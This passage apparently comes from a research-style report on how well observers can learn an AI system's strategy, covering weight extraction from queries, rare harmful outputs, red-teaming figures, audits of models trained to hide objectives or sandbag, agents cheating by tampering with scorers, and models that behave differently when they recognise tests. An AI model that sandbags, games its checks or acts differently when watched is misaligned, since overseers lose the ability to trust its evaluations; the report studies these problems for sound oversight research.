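- the borders of any two connected units cross somewhere
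- the weights avoid an exceptional set that has zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never fall in it

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which a network's outputs on only part of the input space determine its weights, again up to order and scaling. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite sample of inputs is enough to rule out every other network with similar weights, though not necessarily networks with very different ones. These theorems concern uniqueness and do not establish how much work it takes to find the weights.

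### The first reconstructions

Rolnick and Körding also tested a method on small networks, recovering the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher and recovered them much more precisely with fewer queries. The table uses the 2020 paper's figures for both methods.

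| Units in each layer, from input to output | Parameters | Method | Queries | Largest error in a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

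The largest network was trained to recognise handwritten digits. Carlini and colleagues copied it using about 30 queries per parameter, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on any permitted input. No sample of ordinary test images could establish this bound. They could make the copy because they knew the architecture, could submit any list of numbers as an input, and received complete outputs computed with 64-bit precision.

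### Deeper networks

A 2024 paper reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the absolute values of the weights were known and only had to find their signs. In practice, earlier methods had failed beyond the third layer.

Liu and colleagues reconstructed two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using only queries. For the one trained on handwritten digits, they needed nearly 300 million queries and recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that could affect the output. But about a quarter of inputs depended on at least one missing weight, and a single missing weight affected 11 per cent of them. The overall percentage overstates recovery in the later layers because the first layer, the easiest to recover, contains 93 per cent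 of this network's weights. In the last four hidden layers, the share recovered was between 85 and 93 per cent. With sixteen units per layer, the reconstruction stopped at the seventh layer.

Some of the missing weights were "unreachable", meaning they affected the output but had no influence at any point where the unit they fed into switched on or off. More queries of the same kind did not help, but later researchers recovered such weights by instead studying the borders of units in the next layer.

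### Answers that give only a label

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". An observer then cannot measure slopes directly and must study the boundary where one label changes to another. Labels also contain less information in principle, because doubling all of a network's scores leaves every label unchanged.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, reconstructed four trained image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. Each smaller network has roughly 13,500 weights, so reconstructing it took almost 400,000 queries per weight. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 test inputs.

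Those test inputs were random noise, not images, so the figures do not measure how well the copies agree on the classifiers' actual task. The reconstructions also left out units that were active on at most 1 per cent of random inputs. Those units matter particularly to an observer looking for rare departures from normal behaviour, because one of them could make the network respond to a trigger.

The work required may grow quickly with depth. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), showed that a single unit that is almost always active can block label-only reconstruction until the observer recovers its weights. Finding an input that makes such a unit inactive becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper also presents a way around this that uses information from the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic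 Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a change to one slow step of the computation that made label-only extraction several orders of magnitude faster in tests that included LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

### Parts of language models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible next word or part of a word. They recovered it except for an unknown linear transformation, which leaves about a million numbers undetermined for ada. They also found how many internal values feed into the layer (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage). OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this kind of attack harder.

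Knowing a model's last layer hardly helps predict what the model will write, because the values that layer receives depend on all the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past a single layer. Even recovering the rest of the last layer is difficult. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered more of it for a model with a million parameters and 64 internal values. Their method's computing time grows with the sixth power of the number of internal values, so a model with 4,096 of them would take about 69 billion times as long.

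A language model consists mostly of a stack of similar *transformer blocks*, which combine information from different words and then process the result. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reconstructed one complete block with over a million parameters from fewer than 500,000 queries. The copy's relative error was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the block used 64-bit numbers and 0.8 per cent when it used a common 16-bit format. The outputs determined only certain products of the block's internal matrices, but these products are enough to reproduce its behaviour.

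This is a large advance on the networks of 2020, but the block was synthetic, and Zheng and colleagues could submit any numbers in place of words and read the block's output directly. Someone using a commercial chatbot can submit only text and sees only what comes out after many blocks.

### Small networks that nobody can learn efficiently

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that no efficient method can learn every ReLU network of moderate size and a certain fixed depth. This holds even if the observer can query any input and only has to predict the outputs with a small average error, not recover the weights. The proof assumes that at least one of two mathematical problems used in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

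The argument that some neural networks can't feasibly be reconstructed from their answers relies on *pseudorandom functions*. A secret key selects one function from a large family, and nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from random ones. A small network can compute such a function with the key built into its weights. Anyone who learned to predict the network's outputs from queries could tell them from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that this isn't feasible without the key.

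The difficulty here is computation, not a lack of information. Identifying a 256-bit key takes at least 256 yes-or-no answers, and a few hundred would normally leave only one compatible key, but the observer would have no feasible way to find it. In the hidden-branch task, by contrast, checking a candidate is trivial, but each answer rules out only one.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) shows that reconstructing a network accurately on every input can require an impractical number of sampled answers, however much computing power the learner has, while accuracy on average takes far fewer. In a one-input network, three ReLU units can produce an arbitrarily narrow spike, and a sample that misses the spike contains no sign of it.

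These theorems concern the hardest networks in a class, so they are compatible with the successful reconstructions. For networks with one hidden layer, *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a method that is efficient even in the worst case. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) extends efficient recovery to many networks with one more layer, provided that their weights avoid certain coincidences. The networks in the cryptographic proof are designed so that their outputs depend mainly on whether each input is positive or negative. Small changes to an input therefore usually reveal little.

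There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a cipher, and the experiments show that small trained networks can often be reconstructed from their answers. But the experiments are weak evidence about networks with billions of weights, and no evidence about networks designed to prevent reconstruction.

### What a copy would provide

An observer with an exact copy could run it to find out what the system would do in any particular situation, without further access to the original. Finding every situation in which the system behaves unusually would still require a search or an analysis of the weights. The two-unit network is easy to analyze because its formula shows that the output falls until *x* reaches 4 and then rises. Nobody can read 100,480 weights this way. The weights specify every multiplication and addition, but someone would still have to work out whether those steps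 amount to, say, sorting a list or counting its duplicates.

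## Questioning language models for rare behaviour

The methods that copy small networks from their answers do not work on a whole commercial language model, so an observer has to learn about the model by questioning it. The model's state is its *context*, all the text it has received and written so far, divided into *tokens* (words or parts of words). For each context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats until the answer is complete. The model's strategy is therefore a rule that assigns a probability distribution over continuations to every possible context.

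With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10 = 10^50 possible contexts of ten tokens. A tester who had tried a billion every second since the universe began would have covered about one in 2 × 10^23. Excluding gibberish, which makes up most of these contexts, doesn't help much. If ten tokens could plausibly come next at each point, there are still 10^100 contexts of 100 tokens, about a paragraph. Test results are evidence about untested contexts only if the model behaves similarly in them.

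### Rare answers to a single prompt

A tester can also miss a behaviour on a prompt in the test set, because each answer is only one draw from a distribution of possible answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

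An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare errors can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the prompts that never produced a harmful answer. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but one answer per prompt is clearly too few.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal values so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, the estimate from *k* samples is

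(1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers in a tenth of its samples, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Weighting each by 1/1,000 gives a total of 0.05, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful answers.

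On Angell and colleagues' benchmarks, estimating the probability of harm by sampling from an altered model took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it will usually underestimate the probability if the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for a paraphrase.

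### People, search programs and interviewing agents

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its failures. Human red-teamers rely on what a language model has learned from human writing. Pretexts, role-play and flattery can change its answers, and a trick that works once will often work again when reworded. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, also publishes a record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives figures for 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts, but only 1,179 of the people ever succeeded.

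Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. If they didn't, success depended heavily on who was asking, and one group's failed search would be weak evidence of what a more skilled group could find. Persistence matters too. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, attacks on the hardest model to break succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

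Automated search can make progress that no human reader would notice. If a change to a prompt raises the probability of a forbidden answer from one in a billion to one in a million, a tester would still see only refusals, but a program with access to the probabilities can detect the increase and use it to guide the search. One widely used program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens in the prompt to swap.

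The searcher must specify the forbidden answer in advance, so the search does not find behaviours that nobody has thought of. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that a search can fail because it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck before reaching the best prompt. A successful search can also mislead, if the prompt it finds is so odd that no user would type it. A failed search therefore shows only that one program, starting from certain prompts and making certain kinds of changes, found nothing within its budget.

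AI agents can interview a model over many turns, following up on whatever looks strange. They work best when a behaviour leaves traces outside the situations where it causes harm. For example, a model that favours certain users may reveal who they are when an agent asks it to write the user's side of a conversation. To interpret an interview that finds nothing, an observer needs to know how often the same agent finds behaviours that are present. Researchers can measure this by planting known behaviours in models.

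### Looking for behaviour that somebody planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective identified that objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test.

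Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens before naming its ten best guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

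| What the agent could use | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and 50 summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and many prefilled answers, where the model has to continue a given opening | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing as the user | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
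| Chat and a version of the model steered towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them. It never asked for raw text continuations in two thirds of the runs where it could have. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

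White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confessions. The agent's success rate on this group rose from 40.2 per cent to an average of 46.9 per cent across five such tools. In one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's internal values down into recognisable topics. But this model was one of 12 used to develop the tools, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with a black-box tool.

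The hardest group of models had been trained on conversations and with the stronger method of discouraging confessions. Success on this group averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how an unintended behaviour would arise in a real system. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this narrow extra training may leave unusually clear traces, in which case real behaviours would be harder to find.

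At these rates, one failed interview is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour of this kind. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 per cent probability that it has one, and can reliably check the agent's ten guesses. If all ten guesses from an ordinary chat interview are wrong, the probability falls to 39 per cent. With the best tool, it falls to 30 per cent. Repeating the interview helps less than one would expect from the averages, because the agent misses some behaviours nearly every time. If it finds a behaviour in one run out of 16 on average, there is a 36 per cent chance that 16 runs will all miss it.

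Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. A real auditor also has to recognise a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a contest between two teams of three or four people. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during tests. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging.

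In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal values for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. It then classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had declared all five honest.

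The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model. Without the password, their outputs therefore gave little sign that they could do better, and a password is as hard to guess as any other rare trigger. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but they also fired on the double negatives. Further training was the most effective method, and a single correct test answer was enough to bring both sandbaggers up to full performance. The training also improved some of the honest models, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

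The contest had only one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often auditors would fail in general. Its models were also deliberately trained to fool auditors, and Taylor and colleagues note that accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. In both experiments, however, the benefit of fuller access depended on how the auditor used it. Reading internal values gave mixed results in both, while training the model exposed an ability that 160 hours of other work had missed.

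### Forecasting behaviour that the tests did not show

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Jones and colleagues try to use the thousand test prompts to predict how the model will behave on the worst of the billions. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. This number is informative even if every answer the tester sees is harmless.

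Suppose the tests give the first two figures in this table, and the tester wants the last two.

| One prompt in... | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has an elicitation probability of at least | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |

The exponent halves with each step from left to right. If that pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about one time in ten, even though a test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have shown it.

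Jones and colleagues make this pattern a straight line by converting each elicitation probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a higher score, they assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect such a line, because the highest values of many different distributions follow one of a few patterns.

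They checked the forecasts on prompts designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same content. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases and too low in 34 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72 per cent and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

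In another experiment, Jones and colleagues predicted how likely a model was to choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different standing instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.14 in the cases where a forecast matters most, when no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice.

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the method assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second assumption fails easily. In one of the paper's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing no such attacks, in which case the line describes only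 the ordinary prompts. But 891 prompts in use have a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one attack.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Their remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line, which made forecasts much more accurate in their experiments. This may suit a developer, but it changes the system the observer wanted to understand.

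Any such forecast applies to a stated source of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same source, and note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a reference distribution of prompts before estimating how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources.

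### What a hundred clean runs show

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

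If the agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, an observer who watches 100 independent runs will see no cheating with probability 0.992^100, or about 45 per cent. If it cheats in 4.1 per cent of runs, the probability is 0.959^100, or about 1.5 per cent. A hundred runs without cheating are therefore good evidence against the higher rate, since they are about 30 times as likely under the lower one, but poor evidence that the agent never cheats.

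Both rates are averages over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8 per cent could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, someone whose work resembles that scenario should expect 20 cases of cheating in 100 runs, and everyone else should expect none. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If an agent cheats on a variant 20 per cent of the time, five runs will show no cheating about a third of the time, so five repeats are too few to locate the problem reliably.

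*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such concentration in Claude Fable 5.2. On another benchmark, the model's average cheating rate was about 10 per cent, but nearly all the cheating came from two environments.

The measured rate also depends on what the auditor notices, because a log wrongly marked as clean looks the same as evidence of honesty. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its logs. Kouremetis had 1,518 runs by 22 models audited one by one, and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. The first figure is a share of all logs and the second a share of successful runs, and they cover different models, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between the auditors.

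A single confirmed incident can outweigh many clean runs, because it rules out every strategy that never behaves that way. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

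### Models that recognise tests

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually easy opportunity to cheat, and act differently as a result. Its strategy then depends partly on whether it appears to be in a test.

During automated audits described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with white-box tools examined the model's internal values, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) quotes the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation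 awareness* and points out that these figures do not show whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose an audit finds no cheating in any transcript, but in 43 per cent of them the model may have been honest only because it recognised the test. If it had not recognised the test, it might have cheated in anywhere from 0 to 43 per cent of the same scenarios. More tests of the same kind would not narrow this range, because a model that is always honest and one that is honest only when it recognises a test would both keep passing. The range is wider if the white-box tools miss some cases of recognition.

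Testers can measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by changing only those signs. In an environment where Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The experiment shows that Fable 5.2 can respond to an explicit announcement, but not how it would behave if it were sure nobody was testing it. The model may sometimes have recognised the test without the extra line, so even 34 per cent could be lower than the rate in a real task offering the same opportunity.

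## Whether looking inside the system settles its strategy

If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, an observer can try to read its strategy from its internal computation instead of its outputs. The field of *mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out, in terms people can understand, what algorithm a trained neural network carries out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

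A network's weights determine its whole strategy, but an observer who has them, like one who has an exact copy of the network, still does not know which untried inputs would produce unusual behaviour. To predict that without running every input, the observer needs a shorter description of the computation, and several descriptions may fit the same weights.

### Circuits, interventions and alignments

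A *circuit* is a part of a network that connects inputs to outputs. It explains a behaviour only if it can reproduce that behaviour without the rest of the network. The observer also needs a *reading* of the circuit, which is an interpretation of its units' values.

In a *causal intervention*, researchers change a value inside the network while it runs and observe how the output changes. A network is *causally aligned* with an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

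The XOR task has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether they are not both 1 (NAND), then answers 1 if both checks succeed. On the inputs 1 and 0, it answers 1, but if someone replaces the result of its OR check with the result from a run on 0 and 0, it answers 0. If certain units in a network represent the OR check, copying their values from a run on 0 and 0 into a run on 1 and 0 should also change the network's answer from 1 to 0. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of runs to compare. In a perfect alignment, the network and the algorithm give the same answer for all 16 pairs, whichever of the two checks is replaced.

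### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. Four queries reveal all of this network's outputs on the permitted inputs, so any remaining ambiguity is about how it computes them.

Deleting parts of the network and running what was left revealed 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates such as OR and NAND, or 45,543 readings in total. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments between an algorithm and some group of units, with at least one for each algorithm.

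The full list of 24 readings for one circuit, from another XOR network, helps explain these numbers. One unit has a low value when both inputs are 1, a middle value when only one is, and a high value when neither is. The unit computes "not both" if the observer counts the middle value as a 1, and "neither" if the observer counts it as a 0. The middle value is a 1 in twelve of the readings and a 0 in the other twelve.

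Other readings differ only in what the last unit would do if both units feeding it were 0, which no input causes. They are like two taxi strategies that differ only on a road the taxi never takes. An experimenter could distinguish these readings by forcing both units to 0, so intervening would remove some of the ambiguity.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates.

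| Median number of explanations | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect alignments | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. The counts of readings are minimums because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

The number of explanations fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to four, and showed no clear change beyond that. This fits the contravariance principle, since a network that has to learn more gates has less spare capacity.

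They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were about as small as the XOR network, contained 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This suggests that the problem persists with realistic data, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of size, because the search covered only the small part of the network.

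### How serious the ambiguity is

These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. A circuit with one extra connection counts as a new circuit, even if the connection hardly matters. The alignment test also rules out many candidate formulas. In one XOR network, only four of 56 passed.

A stricter test might rule out more explanations. Full *causal abstraction* requires the algorithm to account for all the network's internal states, while the circuit search lets the observer delete units that don't fit. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward the stricter test. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because their experiments did not yield a single simplest one, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

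However, the results of causal abstraction depend on how freely the observer may translate a network's internal values into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if any reversible translation is allowed. They tested this on a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Even untrained models with random weights reached 100 per cent alignment with an algorithm for the task. Since those models had learned nothing, the match must have come from the translation.

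Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, which are built from weighted sums. Their conclusions then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the translation may help show whether a model has learned an algorithm.

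Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can also accept several explanations and use any that works well for that purpose. But explanations that give the same predictions now may give different ones after further training or damage to the network, and then it matters which one is right.

### Several mechanisms in one language model

Language models trained on ordinary text show similar ambiguity. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, does the task with Mary and John. They searched for subnetworks that could choose the right name with every other connection switched off, and applied a penalty when the search reused connections it had already found.

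Two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every case right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections in the two combined. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. The search eventually found 20 good subnetworks. One had only three connections, and the search still found good subnetworks after any one of those three was removed.

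Choosing between two names is an easy test, and a subnetwork that can do the task alone may not be what the full model normally uses. Researchers often check this by removing the subnetwork and testing the rest. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the rest of the model reproduced the behaviour poorly, and treats this as evidence that its circuits are necessary. But both GPT-2 subnetworks pass the same check. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though more than 90 per cent of the other's connections remained. The check therefore cannot show that a circuit is the only one capable of the task.

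*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence for a more compact mechanism. In four language models, disrupting the 20 most important connections lowered a measure of the remaining original behaviour to below 0.1. The paper concludes that the circuits have a small necessary core. The experiment replaced the connections' normal values with values from altered prompts, so the models may have failed partly because they received misleading information. Several mechanisms could also share the same core.

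Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models. The models answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is (Simba). This usually made the model prefer the simpler question's answer, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

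A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For one model, 3 of 10 questions had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the model's preferred answer. The same was true of 7 of 10 questions for another model and 7 of 8 for the third. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident in its original answer, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. This link with confidence is tentative because the models were small and Yavuz chose the line between less and more confident after seeing some of the results.

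Another experiment by Yavuz shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This could be mistaken for evidence that the 12 neurons contained the answer. The model needed them to be on, but there was no sign that they stored anything about a particular city. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

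An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts behaviour that nobody has seen. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which made some circuits small enough to interpret by hand. One circuit tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted that adding more text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did, including in ordinary models of similar ability. They knew which inputs to try from studying the circuit, even though they had not shown that their explanation was the only possible one.

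Using several kinds of evidence can also help, because a circuit that passes one test by accident might fail another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) checks its circuits with two further kinds of causal test.

### The clock and the pizza

Different networks may use different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Their networks used a dial with 59 numbers. They compared two networks that answered every sum correctly and concluded that the networks used different procedures.

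Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. The *clock* procedure adds their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

The *pizza* procedure finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The procedure is named after the slices of the circle that contain the midpoints for pairs with the same sum.

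The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for how strongly each procedure favours a possible answer *c* show the same weakness:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

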